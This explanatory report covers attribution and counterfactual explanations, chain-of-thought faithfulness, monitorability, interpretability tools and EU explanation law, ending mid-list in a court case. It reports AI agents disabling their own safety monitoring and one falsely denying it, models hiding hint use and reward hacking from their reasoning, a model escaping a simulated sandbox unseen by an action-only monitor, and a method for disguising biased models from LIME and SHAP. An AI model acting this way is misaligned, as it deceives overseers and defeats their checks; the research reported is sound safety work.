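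## What can attributions and counterfactuals show about a single prediction?

When the loan applicant asks why the model rated her a bad risk, the bank can give her two kinds of answer. A feature attribution assigns each fact in her file a share of the result, such as 40% for her debt and 60% for the missed payment. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to her file that would have got her the loan. Software can produce both for almost any model without examining its parameters, by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. But the two answer different questions, and the bank has a lot of freedom in how it produces them.

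### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular attribution method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave like a simple formula for people who closely resemble the applicant. For a credit model, it works roughly like this:

1. The software makes several thousand copies of her file and changes some of the facts in each at random.
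2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight of e^(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original file and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few features, that matches the model's scores as closely as possible, especially for the copies with high weights.
5. It reports the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

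LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words to judge each product review. LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered in these models. That is encouraging, but the models were simple enough to understand without LIME.

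LIME generates the altered copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same score. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. A bank that wants to reproduce its explanation later must therefore save the seed and settings for LIME as well as for the model.

### Shapley values and the baseline

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier attempts to apply it to predictions and introduced a version called SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

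Suppose someone reveals the applicant's facts to the model one at a time. Each fact moves the prediction, but the size of the move can depend on which facts came before. A feature's Shapley value is its average move over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

*n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*. *v(S)* is the model's prediction given only the features in *S*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

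Lundberg and Lee showed that only this method of adding up shares meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and its starting point, and a missing feature's share must be zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share must not fall. With 20 features there are over a million sets of features to consider, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

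The theorem leaves open how to handle missing facts. Most models need a value for every feature, so the software must fill the gaps from a baseline, which can be a fixed reference case or a group of other people. In the toy credit formula, s = −4 + 2*d* + 0.8*m*, each feature's share of the score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. The applicant's debt is half her income, and she has one missed payment on file. The averages below are invented.

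| Baseline | Average debt | Average missed payments | Share for her debt | Share for the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30% of income | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Applicants under 25 | 20% of income | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both baselines have a score of −3.2, and both sets of attributions correctly add up to the difference between that and her score of −2.2. But the main reason is the missed payment if the bank compares her with all applicants, and her debt if it compares her with young applicants.

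### The same attribution for two different rules

Suppose one bank refuses a loan if the applicant has a low income *and* high debt (rule A), while another refuses if she has *either* (rule B). Both banks refuse an applicant with a low income and high debt. Let 1 stand for refusal and 0 for approval, and let the baseline be an applicant with neither problem.

| Problems in the file | Rule A | Rule B |
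|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Low income only | 0 | 1 |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features, low income and high debt, can be added in only two orders. Under rule A, whichever feature comes first changes nothing, and the second moves the result from 0 to 1. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = ½. Under rule B, the first feature moves the result from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature again gets (1 + 0)/2 = ½.

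Both banks could therefore tell her that the refusal was half due to her income and half due to her debt. Paying off the debt would be enough to get the loan at the first bank, but at the second she would also need a higher income. Similarly, if the debt belongs to somebody else and was wrongly listed in her file, correcting the record reverses the decision under rule A but not under rule B.

A different baseline does not solve the problem. Suppose half of all applicants have low incomes and, independently, half have high debts. With the average applicant as the baseline, each feature gets 0.375 under rule A and 0.125 under rule B. The numbers now differ between the rules, but the two features still have equal shares under each. An applicant could hardly guess from 0.375 alone that one change would be enough.

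LIME's attributions depend on σ. If all four combinations get equal weight, LIME also gives each feature ½ under both rules. If σ is so small that practically only files with a single change count, each feature gets about 1 under rule A and about 0 under rule B. These values distinguish the two rules, but the zeros suggest that neither income nor debt contributed to the second bank's refusal.

Other kinds of explanation show more of the rule behind a decision. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes LORE, a method that produces an "if … then" rule for the decision, along with rules for changes that would reverse it. The paper also discusses semi-factual explanations, which identify facts that made no difference. For example, the second bank could tell the applicant that it would have refused her even if her debt had been low.

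### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have needed to change for them to get the result they wanted. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Counterfactuals easily distinguish the two rules. The first bank would tell the applicant that lower debt would have been enough, and the second would tell her that she needed both lower debt and a higher income.

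To find a counterfactual, software searches for a changed file x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *f* is the model, *x* is the original file and *y′* is the desired result. The first term is a penalty for missing that result, and the second is a penalty for straying from the original file. The software raises λ until the result is close enough. For the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies (its median absolute deviation), then adding these up. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

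Under the toy formula, the applicant would get her loan if her debt were 37% of her income instead of 50%, because her risk would then be 7.9%. She would also get it if her file showed no missed payment. Which change is smaller depends on the distance measure. Suppose the measure divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation. If more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, that deviation is zero for missed payments, so the bank has to choose another scale.

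Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. With a simpler distance measure, one student's changes included a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. The measure they recommended gave sensible exam scores. For both Black students among the five examples, race also changed to white. This revealed the model's use of race without anyone having to interpret its 941 weights.

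"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" argues that a counterfactual can help someone understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, all without an account of the model's internal logic. Counterfactuals help most with contesting a decision when the person's file contains a mistake. If a bank tells a loan applicant that she would have got the loan without a missed payment on her file, she knows which record to check. An ombudsman can also test the explanation by running the model on the file with the missed payment removed.

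But the counterfactual about her debt is equally true, and if the bank gives her only that one, she may spend a year paying off debt without discovering the mistake. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals for reasons like this. Even several may not reveal discrimination. In the law school example, the explanations for the white students did not mention race, so those students could not have learned of the bias from them.

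A counterfactual is also reliable only if its assumptions about the future hold. Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent, but a new job that raises the applicant's income would reset her years with her employer. The bank may also replace the model before she reapplies.

A counterfactual also does not justify the rule behind the decision. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built software that compares official explanations of public benefits decisions with the law. They applied it to 50 disputed decisions from California's food assistance programme and found that explanations could look complete to a reader and still violate statutory requirements.

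### Does a high share mean that a change would help?

Even if an attribution method gives debt a large share in a refusal, less debt would not necessarily lower the applicant's risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for a class of methods that includes SHAP.

The theorems cover methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same share as it would if its function were the whole model.

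The problem appears even in a model whose only input is debt. Suppose the applicant's risk is 10% and the average risk is 6%. Completeness requires debt's share to be 4 percentage points. Because the share depends only on those two risks, it is the same whether paying off a little of her debt would raise or lower the model's estimate of her risk.

The general result requires three assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values.
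- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to represent certain functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both. The proof changes the model far away from the applicant until the attribution comes out as required, while its behaviour near her stays the same. Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether more debt raises or lowers her risk. Then

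sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of recognising each of the two behaviours correctly. A coin toss scores exactly 1. Rules A and B illustrate a related problem, but they are not an instance of this theorem because their features take only two values.

A worst case over all possible models might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's response to tiny changes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not reliably. On images, every method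 was about as good as guessing.

Attributions can still be useful for simple models. For a linear formula like the toy example, the methods recover the effect of a change exactly. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. A bank could run an ordinary credit model that many times with little computing power.

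*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with correlated features. It partly fixes the problem by assigning shares to groups of features. Under rule A, for example, a grouped attribution could assign the whole refusal to low income and high debt together.

### When methods disagree

The bank could also run several attribution methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25, 22 said they almost always did this, but 21 had often run into disagreements. One data scientist described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted toward refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

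Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. They checked whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order, and whether each feature pushed the prediction in the same direction. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several of the people tested. Disagreement was generally worse on a German dataset of loan applicants, perhaps because it has 20 features rather than seven. It was worse still for news articles, where every word is a feature. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both treated patches of pixels as features.

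Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since LIME with a small σ and SHAP with a distant baseline measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. That may help developers, but explanations can agree without being useful. SHAP and LIME with equal weights agree perfectly about rules A and B, yet the applicant still can't tell from them whether paying off her debt would help.

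### Models built to fool explainers

A dishonest lender can build a system that discriminates against real applicants but appears fair when someone tries to explain its decisions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this with two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Both run the model on altered files, many of which don't resemble any real person's, such as one for a 19-year-old with 30 years at the same employer. The lender can train a detector to recognise these files, then use a biased model for files that look real and a harmless one for files that look artificial.

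Slack and colleagues built models that decided purely by race or, for German loan applicants, sex. They disguised the models to hide this from the explanation methods LIME and SHAP, then measured how often an innocuous feature replaced race or sex as the top reason. With LIME, this happened for every person in the COMPAS data and 91% of the loan applicants. With SHAP, the figures were 84% and 85%. When disguised from LIME, the models gave every real person the same decision as the openly biased versions. When they were disguised from SHAP, only 80% of the loan decisions stayed the same.

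The attack depends on detecting artificial files, so one defence is to make those files more realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. An auditor could also ignore the explanations and count the decisions. Slack's loan model approved one sex and refused the other, so the approval rates among real applicants would make the difference obvious.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

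A bank can mislead the applicant without building a deceptive model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A company working with doctors on a skin cancer detector is in a cooperative setting, while a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue is in an adversarial one.

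In the adversarial case, the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, and sometimes the baseline. It also influences the explanation through the details of the model, since equally accurate models can treat the same applicant differently. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction by the same model and got visibly different results. SHAP attributed a large share to the first feature in the file, while another method attributed the largest share to the ninth. They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason that an examiner could check these explanations against.

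In the toy example, the bank could easily do this through its choice of baseline. If it knows that its records of missed payments are unreliable, it can compare the applicant with people under 25 and report her debt as the main reason, without misstating any number in the explanation.

A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the method and the baseline. Explanations would then be easier to compare, but an attribution still would not tell the applicant what to change, and the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that testing the decisions directly is often better. In their view, a society that is unwilling to give a bank any discretion has to forbid models that nobody can understand.

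### Finding faults with attributions

Attributions have a better record when people use them to find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with the image patches highlighted by LIME. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some may have noticed the snow because they had a second look.

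A second example involved a real flaw in a popular dataset. A classifier distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in message headers. Its accuracy was only 57% on websites about the same subjects. A version trained without many of these words reached 69% on the websites, although it scored lower on the original test. People with no training in machine learning could also improve the classifier by using the explanations to decide which words to remove.

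For a developer or auditor who can test the model, an attribution only has to suggest what to test. If LIME highlights the snow in a photo classified as a wolf, a developer can test the classifier on wolves without snow. If an attribution gives postcodes a large share of a credit model's output, an auditor can change the postcodes and count how many decisions change. A credit applicant usually can't run such tests, so a misleading attribution is more harmful to her.

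### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use models people can understand instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, the institution could use the explanation and discard the model. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may rely on different features from the model. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

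Complicated models also create more opportunities for clerical errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, simple models are no less accurate than complex ones on tables of data with meaningful features, like most credit and criminal records. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1% of one another in accuracy on the same data. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy far more than switching algorithms did.

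This evidence is several years old, and comparison with COMPAS is a weak test. The best simple model in Marx and colleagues' study was wrong about rearrest roughly a third of the time, so perhaps no model can predict it well from such data. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Still, if many different models are equally accurate, as studies of predictive multiplicity have found, one of them is quite likely to be simple.

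*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. A bank would then have to search for a readable formula before it could buy a complicated one. If it found one, an ombudsman could see, for example, that a missed payment adds 0.8 to the score and ask why.

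The proposal is harder to apply to images and text, where individual inputs mean little by themselves. No set of three rules can replace a language model that reads a whole application file. But the bank could use the language model only to extract the applicant's debt and payment record, let her check those figures, and make the decision with a formula that everyone can read.

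## Can a language model's stated reasoning or internal activity explain its answer?

If the bank does let a language model make the recommendation, it also gets an explanation in ordinary English, which no credit formula provides. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the applicant's case, it might go through her income, her debt and the missed payment, and conclude that the bank should refuse. It would read much like a credit officer's notes. Researchers can also study the numbers the model computes internally on the way to an answer.

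An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. Suppose the model marked the applicant down for her postcode but then wrote about her debt. What it wrote may be true, and may even justify the refusal, but it is unfaithful. What the model writes early on can affect its answer, which is some reason to expect faithfulness. But the application file can also affect the answer, so the postcode can influence it without appearing in the reasoning. *Explainability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), concludes that it is still unclear whether models' answers match the reasoning they give.

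### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know the true process, so they test faithfulness by creating a case where they know part of it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint that pointed to a different answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another presented it as the product of unauthorised access to a computer system.
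3. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that the hint made the difference.
4. They checked whether the chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint.

Some answers change by chance, so the rate at which a model mentions the hint when it switches to the hinted option needs a correction. Suppose there are four options, and after the hint is added, 20% of answers switch to the hinted option and 2% switch to each of the other two. Then about 2 of every 20 switches to the hinted option would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 90% attributable to the hint. If the model mentions the hint in 27% of the switches to the hinted option, the corrected rate is 27% / 0.9 = 30%.

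Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For hints that a model should not use, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models were less faithful on harder questions. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six environments where a planted flaw rewarded it for choosing wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

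These rates show how little an omission proves. Suppose the applicant's postcode tips the balance in 20% of the bank's refusals, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those and never otherwise. If the reasoning in her case does not mention her postcode, the probability that it mattered falls only from 20% to

0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

Another kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning to reach it. The results varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

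Neither test can confirm that an individual explanation is accurate. A hint test also detects only the influence of the planted hint, and results from multiple-choice exams may not apply to decisions about loan applications.

### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

The two models in the hint test are now old, and much of the research has moved to a broader property called monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still be useful for monitoring if it reveals what an overseer needs to know.

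Early findings were fairly encouraging. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in reading models' reasoning, but warned that the ability to do so might be easily lost. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that overseers who read the reasoning catch more misbehaviour than those who see only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought typically reveal more.

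Whether this lasts depends largely on how well models can solve problems without writing out their working, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. The text has to contain some of the real calculation only when the model needs to write it down to solve the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models followed instructions about their own reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still didn't correct it.

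AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. According to the institute's figures, cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best previously tested model. Models still struggled to keep specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words, and the tests do not show how often models keep content out of their reasoning without being told to.

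Monitoring only a model's actions is a weaker substitute for monitoring its reasoning than it used to be. When AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) described how oversight was likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) now reports that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

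In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without writing when initial training gives them lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase the model's control over its reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. In March, OpenAI had found the opposite in a small maths model, whose control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. Wang and colleagues call the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning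 as they improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also argues that progress itself causes the problem.

Developers may be able to make a model's reasoning more monitorable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all of them. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. For example, a chain of thought that ends with "so the bank should refuse" predicts the refusal, whatever caused it.

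This trend probably already affects the loan applicant's case. Comparing a debt and a missed payment with a bank's lending rules is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model could reach a recommendation before writing any reasoning. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, in which case the bank would have a model's summary of reasoning that may itself be unfaithful.

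### An agent's false denial

The bank could also question the model afterwards, but the model might answer falsely. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but acknowledged it had no satisfying explanation.

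A model produces its answer to "Did you do this?" the same way it produces any other output, so the answer may not match what happened and might differ on another run. This is a problem whether or not the agent was lying. OpenAI could call the denial false only because it had other evidence of the agent's actions.

A self-report is therefore closer to testimony than to a record, but a court can't test it as it would test a credit officer's answers under oath. The threat of a penalty doesn't deter a model, and if someone opens a new conversation three months later, the model has no access to the loan file except for what they paste in. Someone can alter an automatic log of the agent's commands or switch it off, but the log's contents don't depend on how the agent describes itself.

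### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own account by tracing its calculations. This is difficult because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called attribution graphs:

1. They trained a "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original, using 30 million features in place of its neurons. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6.
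2. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active. They copied from the original the pattern by which it moves information between tokens, and added error terms for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.
3. They calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others and the final output, then drew the result as a graph and removed the minor connections.
4. They labelled the features by looking at texts in which each was active, and grouped similar ones.
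5. They tested the graph on the original model by suppressing or replacing features and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

The last step matters most because the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Claude. For example, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the graph showed Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude wrote "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so even this simple answer had more than one cause.

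To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other deals only with the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

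That description is a good justification of 95, and anyone can check it, but it isn't how Claude reached the answer. Claude presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, while it learned to do addition by whatever method predicted the right digits. A bank's model could similarly have learned to write good credit memos separately from learning which applicants to refuse.

In another case, similar to the hint test, Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's internal activity as it worked on a maths problem it could not easily solve, with a suggested answer from the user. The graph showed that Claude worked backwards from the suggestion and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it, though its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation.

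The researchers also examined a model that another group had trained to score well with a flawed grading system and not to reveal this when asked. Features related to the grader's biases were active in all 100 short conversations they tried. One bias was towards poems that ended with an extra verse about the task. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of the model starting that verse from about 48% to 12%. A self-report would miss this sort of goal, but the researchers knew that the model had a hidden goal before they looked.

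A medical example is closer to a decision about a person. For a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to that answer passed through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. But in a case of suspected heart disease, they couldn't tell from the graph whether Claude was weighing one diagnosis against another.

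Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are drawn from these successes, and even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An ombudsman who ordered such an analysis of one refusal would probably get no useful answer. Each graph also covers the choice of only one token in a recommendation that contains hundreds.

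### Translating activity into text

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and partial accounts have become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because investigators increasingly want to know what led a model to misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained.

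Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. One tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number in the calculation would change if an earlier one changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a fixed rule for converting a layer's activity into words. Some positions add mostly noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the results by sorting the activity into clusters, giving little weight to clusters that produced poor readings, and filtering out spurious words.

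Suppose a lens applied to the bank's model showed "immigrant" while the written reasoning discussed only debt. This would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not show that the concept affected the recommendation, since a model can represent a concept without using it. The word might also be noise that the filter missed. An investigator could test for an effect by suppressing the concept inside the model, or more simply by changing the applicant's name and running the file again.

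Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

An investigator may also want to know where a model learned to produce an answer. Influence functions estimate how much more likely an output *y* would have been if a training document *z* had counted for slightly more:

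influence(z) ≈ −∇log p(y|x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here *x* is the prompt, *L(z)* is the model's prediction error on the document, ∇ lists the rate of change for each parameter, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the finished model. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. At that size *H* is far too large to compute, so they approximated it. The formula also describes only a tiny change in the weight of one document, while a model's tendency to distrust certain applicants may come from thousands of documents.

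A more practical method is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace (Liu et al., 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training data in seconds for passages that match a model's answer word for word. If a model falsely accused someone, the search could find a web page with the same accusation. But a match does not prove that the page caused the answer, and the search misses paraphrases. It also requires access to the training data, which the developers of OLMo publish and most large providers do not.

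### What could a court or regulator do with this evidence?

Written reasoning is most useful as evidence against the party that relies on it. If the model wrote that the applicant's postcode made her a bad risk, and the bank stored that text without reading it, a court could treat the text as evidence that the bank could have discovered the problem. Her lawyer would still need to show that the postcode affected the decision, because a model might mention a factor that had no effect. Reasoning that discusses only her debt does little to clear the bank, because models in the hint tests usually left out what had influenced their answers.

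Judges may give such text more weight than it deserves because it reads so well. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that fluent output encourages lawyers to rely on it uncritically, and cites a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an opinion in 2025 after it turned out to contain fabricated quotations.

Attribution graphs and word readings would probably reach a court through an expert witness. The expert would struggle to meet a standard that requires a known error rate, because success on a quarter of prompts is not an error rate, and nobody has measured how often a satisfying graph is wrong about a loan file. A regulator deciding where to inspect next can work with weaker evidence. It could treat a suspicious reading as a lead and request tests on a few thousand files, much as a tax authority follows up an odd return.

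Interventions are better evidence of causation. If suppressing a feature in the original model turns most of the refusals on the applicant's file into approvals, the effect on the output has been measured, and an opposing expert can repeat the test. Experts could still dispute what the feature represents and whether suppressing it also disturbed something else. The test requires the model's weights, which usually only the provider has. Without them, the bank and the ombudsman could only change the postcode in the file and compare the answers, though that requires no theory of what happens inside the model.

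## What explanation does the law owe a person affected by an automated decision?

The loan applicant can't test the bank's model, but she can ask the bank why it refused her. How much the bank has to tell her depends on where she lives. In the European Union she may have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and another under the AI Act. In the United States, federal law has entitled refused borrowers to specific reasons since the 1970s, and some states have added rules about automated decisions.

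### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case, the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by a credit bureau, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The bureau challenged the order in court, claiming that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more. It had already told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the score came about. The bureau still told her nothing more,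 yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had complied. CK then challenged the city's decision in court.

The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the bureau's information did not fit the outcome. The information showed that CK had very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she was a bad risk even for €10 a month. The bureau may have sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, or weighted her data differently from how it claimed, and CK had no way to find out. The court reasoned that a right to an explanation is useless if people can't check the explanation, because a company can then give a false one.

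The court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert wanted the bureau to disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in their thirties gets the same points for age
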